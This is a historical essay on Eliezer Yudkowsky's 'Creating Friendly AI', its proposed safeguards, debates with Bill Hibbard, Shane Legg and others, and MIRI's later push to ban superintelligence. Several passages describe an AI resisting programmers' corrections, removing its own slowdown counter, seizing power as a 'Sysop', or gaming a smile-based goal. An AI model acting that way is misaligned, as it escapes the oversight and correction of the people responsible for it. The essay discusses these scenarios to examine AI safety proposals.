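Under another safeguard, "controlled ascent", the AI is supposed to slow down when it improves faster than people can check. In Yudkowsky's example, the AI counts its own improvements. After 50,000 without human review, the value it places on further growth falls from +1,000 to −100, and it calls the programmers. If the count reaches 51,000, the value drops to −10,000 and the AI stops until they arrive. A superintelligence could easily remove this counter, so it helps only if the AI understands why slowing down is a good idea.

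### Selfishness as an evolved trait

Yudkowsky thought most people imagined AIs as humans in disguise, who would resent their makers and eventually rebel. In a chapter called "Beyond Anthropomorphism" he argued that selfishness is a product of evolution, and he summed up part of the argument in a slogan: "Observer-biased beliefs evolve in imperfectly deceptive social organisms." Humans compete for influence by persuading each other, and they can partly detect lies, so someone who sincerely believes that his rule would be good for the tribe is more persuasive than someone who knows he is lying. Evolution therefore favors people who sincerely overestimate how much others would gain from their rule, and so a revolutionary can seize power with good intentions and still abuse it.

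As Yudkowsky had already told Lorrey, a designed mind need not share the traits that humans evolved. He made an exception for AIs that programmers breed through a process resembling evolution, a method he considered unsafe.

This is a good reason not to expect resentment from an AI, but an AI can be dangerous without it. Yudkowsky discussed a story much like Minsky's, in which someone asks an AI to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that was unsolved in 2001. The AI turns the solar system into computing hardware and kills everyone in the process. Yudkowsky replied that the story frightens people only because they all recognize the result as unfriendly. An AI that fully understood how humans make that judgment might not need crude prohibitions. But it would also have to act on the judgment, and by September 2000 he had accepted that intelligence alone does not ensure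 this.

### Correcting a mistaken goal

Yudkowsky therefore distinguished between an AI that decides a particular case correctly, an AI that can learn to decide correctly, and an AI that wants to learn. He called the last of these the problem of structure and thought it was unique to Friendly AI.

Suppose a programmer builds an AI to control a city's traffic, a job Yudkowsky also used as an illustration, and tells it to minimize accidents. The AI works out that closing every road would prevent all accidents. The programmer says this is not what she meant. If minimizing accidents is the AI's supergoal, the goal it holds for its own sake, it has a reason to ignore her, because accepting the correction would mean opening the roads and allowing more accidents.

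Yudkowsky made Friendliness the supergoal. It was supposed to be the source of every other goal's value, not a rule that overrides competing goals, so preventing accidents is worth something only as far as it helps people. That value also had to depend on actual consequences. For example, green lights usually get cars moving, and moving cars usually get people home. But green lights in every direction would make cars collide, so they would have no value despite those usual effects.

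This still fails if the programmer describes Friendliness itself wrongly. Yudkowsky's answer was "external reference semantics", in which the AI treats what the programmer tells it as sensory data about the goal it should have, much as a thermometer reading is data about the temperature.

Here is an illustration with made-up numbers. The AI is 70 percent confident that she wants the fewest accidents at any cost, and 30 percent confident that she wants people to travel safely. She would object to closing the roads with 5 percent probability in the first case and 95 percent in the second. When she objects, Bayes's rule gives the probability that she wants safe travel:

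(0.30 × 0.95) ÷ (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.05) ≈ 0.89

The AI opens the roads. It has no reason to stop her from objecting, because it is trying to find out what the right goal is. It would learn nothing from her approval if it tricked her into giving it.

This depends on the AI treating her objections as good evidence. In June 2002 Yudkowsky wrote an imaginary conversation on this point, which he thought should have been in the original document. A programmer advises an AI named Aileen to assume it is wrong whenever its programmers are horrified, as long as it is less intelligent than humans. Aileen answers that doubting every statement a little does not make it doubt in the direction the programmer wants. The programmer replies that all of Aileen's reasoning about its goals depends on what the programmers intended, and that it can probably recover from going along with programmers who are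 wrong, but probably not from defying programmers who are right.

The programmer may also mean what she says and be wrong. Suppose she drives to work and tells the AI that delays to pedestrians do not matter. Under "shaper/anchor semantics", the AI looks for what led her to this view. Shapers are the forces that produce people's moral philosophies, and anchors are particular judgments that help the AI infer them. The AI might find that she shares the common belief that everyone's time matters but that her commute has biased her. It should then keep the belief and discount the bias.

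Some moral disagreements are partly factual. Yudkowsky imagined a planet where the Dexters and the Sinisters fight bitterly over which side of the road to drive on. Both want fewer deaths but disagree about which side is safer. A Friendly AI would keep their shared aim and answer the factual question.

To remove the programmers' personal influence, the AI would look for the sources of morality that humans have in common. Bill Hibbard, an early critic of the Institute, wrote in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003) that the AI would divide people's minds into "panhuman", "gaussian" and "personality" layers and derive an altruistic morality from the first two. The gaussian layer contains traits that vary among people along a bell curve. The AI was supposed to absorb the way humans correct their goals over time, rather than one person's goals at one moment, so Yudkowsky objected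 in July 2001 when Anders Sandberg, another Extropian, wrote of "pre-programmed friendliness".

When a list member asked in 2002 what evidence there was for a shared human basis of morality, Yudkowsky referred him to the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, who argue that complex adaptations almost always belong to a whole species. Their argument supports the idea that humans share mental machinery, but people could share it and still reach different moral conclusions. By Yudkowsky's own argument, the shared machinery also includes a bias toward oneself. The AI would have to decide which human traits to learn from and which to correct, and it could not do this just by finding out which traits are universal.

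The code may also be at fault. Suppose a bug makes the traffic AI treat its first instruction as certain. In the calculation above, a starting probability of 100 percent stays at 100 percent whatever the programmer says, so she cannot talk the AI out of its mistake. Yudkowsky designed "causal validity semantics" for such cases. The AI sees its own code as the result of a series of causes and judges whether each was legitimate. It would accept the programmers' wish to help people as a legitimate cause of its goals, but not a typing error. An AI that found the error could tell the programmers, "Hey, you should have built me this way," as he wrote in 2002.

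The programmers' horror would be a useful but fallible clue. In the conversation with Aileen, the programmer mentions selfish programmers horrified that their AI has become altruistic and will not make them kings of the world. The test is whether they would change their minds if they became more intelligent.

The weakness of this idea is that the AI has to examine its construction using abilities that came from that construction. If the bug affects how it judges causes, it may decide the bug is legitimate. Yudkowsky hoped to reduce this danger by giving the AI many overlapping ways to recognize a mistake, though he conceded that enough simultaneous errors could break any system. He also proposed "wisdom tournaments", in which the AI works out what it would have done if it had been less intelligent, biased or misinformed. Nobody had built any of this, so his confidence depended on being unable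 to think of a failure the design did not cover. In 2002 he called two years without finding one "a fairly good track record".

### The Sysop

Yudkowsky spent less effort on what a Friendly AI should do. His working model was "volition-based Friendliness", which means fulfilling people's requests and preventing harm they have not chosen. On a large scale, he thought this would probably lead to a "Sysop", a superintelligence acting as the operating system for all the matter in the solar system. Under a Sysop, killing someone without permission would be as impossible as breaking a law of physics. Each person alive might receive one six-billionth of the solar system and could either move into a computer or stay on Earth.

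He preferred this to many independent superintelligences, each running its own community. If new ones kept appearing, one would eventually be an aggressor and take over everyone without strong enough defenses. If the defenses were perfect, a community's ruler could torture its inhabitants and nobody outside could help them.

Yudkowsky stressed that the AI, not its programmers, would decide whether to adopt the Sysop plan, and would do so only if it predicted good results. He saw no good reason for a Friendly AI not to acquire as much power as possible, as fast as possible, but acknowledged that this conclusion depended on power corrupting only humans. If he was wrong about that, people might have no way to take the power back.

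### The case against regulation and relinquishment

By 2001 Yudkowsky was using Bostrom's term "existential risk", meaning a danger that could wipe out humanity or permanently cripple its potential. On 30 April he used the idea against Eugene Leitl, who had called building such an AI a "monumentally bad idea" and wanted everyone to wait until they were ready. Yudkowsky argued that people who cannot tolerate any existential risk will make bad choices. They will reject a fixed 20 percent risk in favor of a gamble with a 1 percent chance of no risk and a 99 percent chance of a 60 percent risk. The gamble's total risk is 0.99 × 60 = 59.4 percent, almost three times as high.

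The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends mostly on the assumption that an attempt to give up the technology has a 1 percent chance of success. With the same 60 and 20 percent risks, giving it up would be safer if that chance were more than two in three. Leitl had also asked for a delay, which might reduce the 20 percent risk if researchers used the time well.

In the policy chapter, Yudkowsky argued against delay. Faster computers make it easier for people who understand little about AI to build one, but they do not make it easier to build a Friendly one. If computers became fast enough, any good programmer might be able to create an AI, or one might arise by accident. Yudkowsky concluded that someone should build a Friendly AI soon after AI first became feasible. But he also expected to improve his theory "with time and experience", which a delay would give him.

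Yudkowsky thought relinquishment was impossible anyway. Bill Joy had written that "we" must give up dangerous technologies, and Yudkowsky replied that humanity was not unified enough for there to be such a "we". He argued that if some governments banned AI, computers would keep improving until other countries, then small groups and finally a lone programmer could build it. He suggested that anyone who claimed they could stop computing worldwide should first get rid of nuclear weapons, which have few or no civilian uses.

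Yudkowsky expected regulation to do harm because legislators would choose rules that sounded strict, such as unbreakable Asimov Laws, and regard the AI's ability to revise its goals as a loophole. Even a good theory would be hard to enforce. He compared it to a law requiring well-organized code, which could force programmers who did not understand the idea to imitate its appearance but not to do it properly. He thought a review board would help only if at least one leading project was less competent than the board, and that it might do harm by imposing its ideas on all the others. He preferred to trust that the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who would be most likely to make their AI Friendly. That is a weak basis for safety, since talent for building AI does not guarantee concern about its effects.

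Yudkowsky recommended "selective support", which meant choosing which technology should come first and helping it along. This could do some good before its supporters had political power. He thought safety would not slow a project down much, because making an AI Friendly should take at most a tenth of the programming time needed for the rest of it. But if computers became so powerful that careless methods worked just as well, a project that ignored safety could win. He thought humanity might then survive ten leading projects, but not a hundred.

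### The Guidelines

The Institute released the "SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI" together with version 1.0 of "Creating Friendly AI" on 15 June 2001. The Guidelines gave AI developers the Institute's recommendations for building Friendly AI, and "Creating Friendly AI" explained the reasoning behind them. According to Yudkowsky, the Guidelines included design features that might soon become necessary "to ensure forward compatibility", so a project would have to add them before its AI was advanced enough to need them. The policy chapter describes the Institute's efforts to persuade other projects to adopt Friendly AI.

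Hibbard quoted some of the design recommendations in his critique. They cover changes to the AI's supergoals, what it should consider "valid" and "good", its programmers' intentions, and the possibility that it is mistaken. One is that an AI with causal validity semantics must represent the chain of causes that produced it. Someone who had not read the longer document would have had trouble applying this, and Hibbard objected that the Guidelines did not rigorously define such terms.

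The Guidelines were an AI counterpart to the Foresight Institute's nanotechnology guidelines, which grew out of a February 1999 workshop in Monterey, California, and consist of assumptions, principles and specific recommendations for developing the technology responsibly. Yudkowsky pointed out that the comparison was limited because compliance was harder to check for AI. Under one of Foresight's rules, a self-replicating device should encrypt its blueprint so that any copying error makes the blueprint useless, and an inspector can check this fairly easily. He knew of no similar way to check whether programmers had been honest with themselves about the goals they gave an AI.

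### First reactions

Version 1.0 opened with two endorsements. Ben Goertzel, who had disagreed with Yudkowsky about how quickly an AI would rise, called it "the most intelligent writing about AI that I've read in many years". Eric Drexler, the nanotechnology pioneer who chaired the Foresight Institute, wrote that the Singularity Institute had begun to fill a large blank in the picture of humanity's future. Drexler praised the institute for taking up the question but did not say whether the design would work.

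Wired had covered the April draft almost immediately, publishing Declan McCullagh's article "Making HAL Your Pal" on 19 April. Yudkowsky replied to McCullagh the same day, and Leitl (2001) forwarded the reply to the Extropians list in *More on Singularity and group releases Friendly AI guidelines*. Yudkowsky liked the headline but thought the article was too much about him and too little about his ideas. He wished it had mentioned probabilistic supergoals, or at least that Friendliness is what the AI wants rather than something people impose on it. He expected hostile reactions and thought there was a good chance of government interference. He wrote that he was doing the work because it offered the best chance available, not necessarily because he thought it would succeed.

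On the list, Yudkowsky complained that he had finally convinced the transhumanists he was "for real" and now had to convince everyone else. Leitl answered that Yudkowsky was certainly real but his project was not, and again asked for a "killer demo". Adrian Tymes, who had once offered to help program part of Yudkowsky's plan, agreed with Leitl. Yudkowsky had already admitted in his reply to McCullagh that the Institute had no code and was begging people for the money to start writing some.

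## Criticism and revision, 2002 to 2026

By the summer of 2001 Yudkowsky no longer assumed that any superintelligence would be good, but he kept most of the plans he had built on that assumption. In 2008 he wrote that he should have stopped and rethought everything. Instead, the Institute had planned to start coding as soon as it had enough money. At the time, he still considered openness good and scientific secrecy bad, and he repeated the arguments against relinquishment that he had used when he thought AI could do no harm.

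He blamed this on how gradually he had changed his mind. Friendly AI began as a backup for the unlikely case that life had no meaning, so he could admit a 10 percent chance that his old theory was wrong, then 20 percent, and patch his arguments a little each time. He never had to face one large failure that put the whole strategy in doubt.

Yudkowsky's messages from the time only partly fit his later account. In November 2000 he had already told the Extropians that he no longer took objective morality for granted, which was a bigger admission than he remembered making. In September 2000 he had also defended keeping the Institute's technology private, although he published his theory. But his April 2001 reply to McCullagh shows that he was right about the hurry.

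### "I'm not ready"

Yudkowsky dates the real break in his thinking to late 2002. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, a 2008 essay, he recalls realizing that his 1997 AI proposals would have killed him if they had done anything at all. He would not say that he had almost destroyed the world, because that would have flattered him. He also rejected the excuse that he had no code to run, since he had fully intended to write it.

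Yudkowsky still defended his design in June 2002, but by May 2003, in a message to the SL4 mailing list, he described "Creating Friendly AI" as "confessedly incomplete".

Yudkowsky decided to stop planning to write code and to say that he did not yet know how to build a safe AI. In an essay, he wrote that this was hard to admit among AI researchers because they respected people who had code, or who at least said they would start once they had funding. Goertzel commented on the essay that Yudkowsky was describing theoretical AI research, which plenty of academics did, though he doubted that theory alone would produce the big breakthroughs.

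Yudkowsky had earlier justified going ahead by comparing his project with the alternatives. He now thought that even the best available project could kill everyone, because he was "not being graded on a curve". He had claimed to account for the risk of a fundamental mistake, but the possibility had never felt real to him. He concluded that, given his ignorance, only a rule against proceeding until he knew it was safe could have saved him.

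Shane Legg, an AI researcher who co-founded DeepMind two years later, objected to this in the comments. He expected solving Friendliness to take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a small group that insisted on solving it first would probably lose the race, and its work would make no difference. He also thought that people working on Friendliness without a concrete AI design would miss important things. If someone was going to switch on a superintelligence, he preferred one that would "only probably kill us" to one whose builders had never considered safety.

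Yudkowsky replied that Friendliness was not a part that someone could add to a finished AI. "'Do the right thing' is not a module, it is the AI," he wrote. He described research on Friendly AI as AI research that ruled out the unstable designs. He told Legg to ignore rivals and time pressure, because a shortage of time would not make the problem easier.

Another commenter, Vladimir, argued that going faster was pointless without knowing that the plan led to a good outcome. Suppose, for illustration, that a careless rival's AI would kill everyone with 99 percent probability and a hurried but safety-minded one with 90 percent. If the rival will otherwise win, hurrying raises the chance of survival from 1 percent to 10 percent, and Legg is right. One person who replied to Legg accepted this reasoning, and even agreed that a plan known to have a 1 percent chance of success should go ahead if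 disaster was otherwise 99.9 percent certain. The disagreement was over whether anyone with a hurried design could know that its chance was 10 percent and not practically zero. Yudkowsky thought people were treating their ignorance of how a design would fail as evidence that it might work. In 2008 he had no answer to Legg's prediction that someone else would finish first.

### Hibbard and the politics of AI

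On 9 May 2003 Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin, sent the SL4 mailing list a critique of the Singularity Institute's Guidelines. He wrote that individual researchers might have the breakthrough ideas, but the most powerful AIs would run on computers costing five billion dollars, and the corporations and governments that owned the computers would choose the AIs' values. "Creating Friendly AI" relied on the brightest researchers to make AI safe. Hibbard thought researchers would not get to make that choice, because wealthy organizations could hire them or buy their work, and governments could seize it. He thought the only protection was a public movement strong enough to make elected governments regulate the owners.

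Yudkowsky answered the next day that few people wanted to destroy the world, and that the danger was people doing it by accident. He argued that a company that tried to build an AI to serve its profits would not get one that obeyed it, because the AI "would not hear what they thought they had said." People fighting over an AI's values were therefore fighting over "who gets to commit suicide." He thought anyone who could give an AI any values at all could give it values that represented humanity, and he found it hard to believe that such a person would want anything "so small and mean" as profit or power.

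The first part of this answer is strong, since greedy people gain nothing from an AI that nobody can control. The second part again relies on talented people having good motives. Greed can also cause accidents by making people hurry. Hibbard made this point on 26 May, writing that even well-meaning institutions might fatally compromise safety for mildly selfish reasons.

Yudkowsky also doubted that rules could help. He said he could not write guidelines that would make a project safe unless its researchers understood the problem well enough to have written them themselves. This was a good argument against government inspectors, but it also implied that the Institute's own Guidelines, then less than two years old, could not make a project safe if its researchers lacked that understanding. Hibbard replied that designers would have to convince the regulators, as they do with other dangerous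 technologies. He added that projects that refused to cooperate would have to hide their computers and staff, which would slow them down.

Goertzel thought Yudkowsky and Hibbard disagreed mainly about how fast AI would improve. There would be time for regulation and peer review only if it improved gradually. Hibbard expected years or decades to pass between the first intelligent machines and the Singularity, and he did not want regulation to begin until somebody made a real breakthrough.

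On 26 May Yudkowsky gave Hibbard a challenge that he said had defeated every supporter of regulation so far. He asked for one specific rule, detailed enough to enforce, that would improve the chances of a safe Singularity. Three days later Hibbard proposed that any machine that learned and could perform at least about 10¹⁵ operations per second must have human happiness as its only initial value. He then suggested how to enforce it:

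- Only a government project could build such machines or, in a looser version, licensed private projects with inspectors on their design teams could do so too.
- Chips above a thousandth or a ten-thousandth of the limit would stop working in large clusters that lacked an inspection certificate, or would go only to inspected computing centers.
- Treaties would ban military use of such machines and set up international inspection bodies like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

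Hibbard pointed out some of the weaknesses in the rule. A project might reach human-level intelligence on a ten-thousandth of the computing power, or a dictator might buy a million game consoles. A fixed limit also goes out of date. A single Nvidia H100, a data-center chip from 2022, can do roughly 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second. But Hibbard had met the challenge as Yudkowsky stated it, whether or not the rule would make anyone safer.

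Yudkowsky thought it would do the opposite. He wrote that day that democracy had "known bugs" and that Congress was dangerous because it could not understand how little it knew. Hibbard thanked him for his honesty and said that everyone would have to decide whether to trust their elected representatives or the Singularity Institute. Three years later, in *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Hibbard (2006) pressed the point again, asking whether the Institute intended to build AI first and have it take over the world before governments could react, and if not, how it would enforce its design without them. The Sysop chapter of "Creating Friendly AI" comes uncomfortably close to describing such a plan, though there the AI makes the decision.

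### Where an AI's values come from

The challenge also exposed a problem with Hibbard's choice of value. His AI would learn to recognize happiness from people's faces, voices and body language. Yudkowsky replied that drugged people would satisfy such an AI, and so would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins." The AI would seem to work well until it had the power to replace humans with something easier to keep smiling.

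Hibbard answered that only an unintelligent machine would behave this way. An intelligent one, he argued, would have a model of the world and would learn that people's long-term happiness depends on things like family, freedom and meaningful work. He compared such a machine to a baby, who first loves its mother for warmth and milk and later for much more. He added that he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice but had never thought of replacing her with "a doll and a tape recording."

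But Hibbard cared about his wife as well as the sound. An AI with a better model of the world knows more about what produces smiles, including mannequins, but that knowledge does not by itself give it a reason to prefer people. Hibbard expected better understanding to produce better motives, much as Yudkowsky had in the 1990s, although Hibbard had written that same week that "values and intelligence are independent".

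Yudkowsky later repeated the objection with molecular smiley faces in place of the mannequins. *Magical Categories* recounts Hibbard's protest that an AI this capable would recognize human expressions better than people do and could not be fooled by tiny pictures. Better recognition might rule out the pictures, but it would not rule out the drugged people, who are human and really are smiling.

Hibbard's criticism of the Institute's own design was stronger. He argued that Yudkowsky's objection applied to any value defined clearly enough for an AI to use from the start, and that the Guidelines avoided it by leaving the supergoal so vague that designers could interpret it however they liked. "Creating Friendly AI" defined Friendliness, but in a way that required the AI to understand most human minds in great depth, which only a superintelligence could do. Hibbard asked what values would guide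 the AI until then. Durant Schoon, another list member, defended the Guidelines by saying they were about minds that derive their own values, and Hibbard replied that values can only be derived from other values.

Yudkowsky conceded much of this criticism. He wrote that a finished theory would have to describe everything in terms of physical things, the AI's sensory information and computations it knew how to perform. It would also have to specify how to teach the AI, and he had no complete specification. In the meantime, he wrote, a young AI should stay out of the real world and, if it had to act, do what its programmer said. Hibbard agreed about limiting the AI's actions but noted that it could hardly learn what humans have in common without access to many of them.

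In 2004 Yudkowsky replaced the account of Friendliness in "Creating Friendly AI" with "Coherent Extrapolated Volition", which proposed that the AI work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together. The AI would then act where those wishes agreed. In June 2006 Yudkowsky circulated a new chapter on AI risk as the standard introduction to Friendly AI. He later declared everything he had written up to 2002 obsolete.

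### From building AI to prohibiting it

Yudkowsky was slower to change his mind about governments. In 2008 he still thought the usual warnings about regulation were more or less correct, but he had come to think his hopes for science and private industry were just as mistaken. The Institute, later MIRI, kept looking for a theory that would make AI safe.

By 2022 Yudkowsky expected the search for a solution to the alignment problem, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend, to fail. In a post on 1 April that year, he announced, ostensibly as a joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity" (Kraus, 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). He wrote that humanity was not going to solve the problem "or even try very hard".

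MIRI then turned to preventing superintelligence. According to a passage quoted in the discussion of the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, a former Google engineer who is now MIRI's president, thought that people at their present level of intelligence should not attempt alignment at all. They wanted countries to delay powerful AI long enough to enhance human intelligence, so that smarter people could solve alignment. Yudkowsky had long liked this idea. In December 2002 he had offered his ideas on human enhancement to anyone who would spend at least a hundred million dollars a year on it, and explained that the Institute worked on AI because nobody would spend that much.

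*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which Yudkowsky co-wrote, predicted human extinction if researchers built superintelligence with anything like current methods, and called for an aggressive policy response. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The Decoder (*If anyone builds it, everyone dies, researchers warn*) described the book as a call for a global shutdown and noted that Yudkowsky had earlier been willing to authorize military strikes on rogue data centers. Yudkowsky told Albergotti (2025, *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*) that somebody had to say what was happening "and then see how the world responds."

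Some politicians have responded with bills to ban superintelligent AI in the United States and Britain, as Perrigo (2026) reported in September in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*. In 2003 Hibbard had cited SL4's discussion of testimony before Congressman Brad Sherman's committee as evidence that Singularitarians would resist regulation. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) proudly noted in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* that Sherman held up Yudkowsky's book in Congress in January 2026.

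MIRI's work is now largely political. In November 2025 its Technical Governance Team published a draft international agreement that would limit the scale of AI training and track AI chips to verify compliance. Hibbard had proposed similar tools when Yudkowsky challenged him to name an enforceable rule, but Hibbard wanted to regulate advanced AI and considered a ban impossible. MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) introduced a news channel about AI and reported that the governance team had six new papers. In late 2026 Yudkowsky endorsed a policy piece by his colleague Aaron Scher, in which MIRI says it has warned of extinction "for over two decades". That is fair counting from "Creating Friendly AI", but at the time the Institute was also raising money to build a superintelligence.

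Yudkowsky's apparent reversal, from opposing relinquishment in 2001 to supporting a ban, does not require him to be more optimistic about politics. When he argued against Leitl in April 2001, he assumed that building AI was much less dangerous than trying and failing to ban it. If AI built with present methods is 95 percent likely to kill everyone, whoever builds it, then going ahead is as dangerous as a failed ban, and even a 1 percent chance of success makes a ban the better choice, with a total risk of about 94 percent. In 2001 he also thought he could build a Friendly AI, which a ban would have meant giving up, but he no longer thinks anyone can build one soon.

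His practical objections from 2001 still need answers. He had told Joy that humanity was not unified enough to give anything up. MIRI now publishes a memo, updated in October 2026, that collects Chinese statements as evidence that China is willing to cooperate on governing AI, but a country willing to talk could still refuse inspections. He had also warned that computers would keep improving under a ban until a small group could build AI alone. Controls on chips could delay this, but better algorithms would still reduce the computing power needed, so a ban might have to get stricter over time. Under MIRI's plan, the ban has to last only until enhanced humans can take over the problem, and nobody knows how long that would take.

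Critics have also used Yudkowsky's early forecasts against him. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) recalled that he once said nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010", though the reviewer added that a serial doom-monger can still be right. "The Plan to Singularity" had treated 2010 only as a deadline, but he was still wrong about how urgent nanotechnology was. That mistake is a good reason to be skeptical of Soares's estimate, reported in Gioino's *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* (2026), that humanity more likely than not has less than ten years left. It is weaker evidence against the book's main claim, which is about what a superintelligence would do, not when it will arrive.
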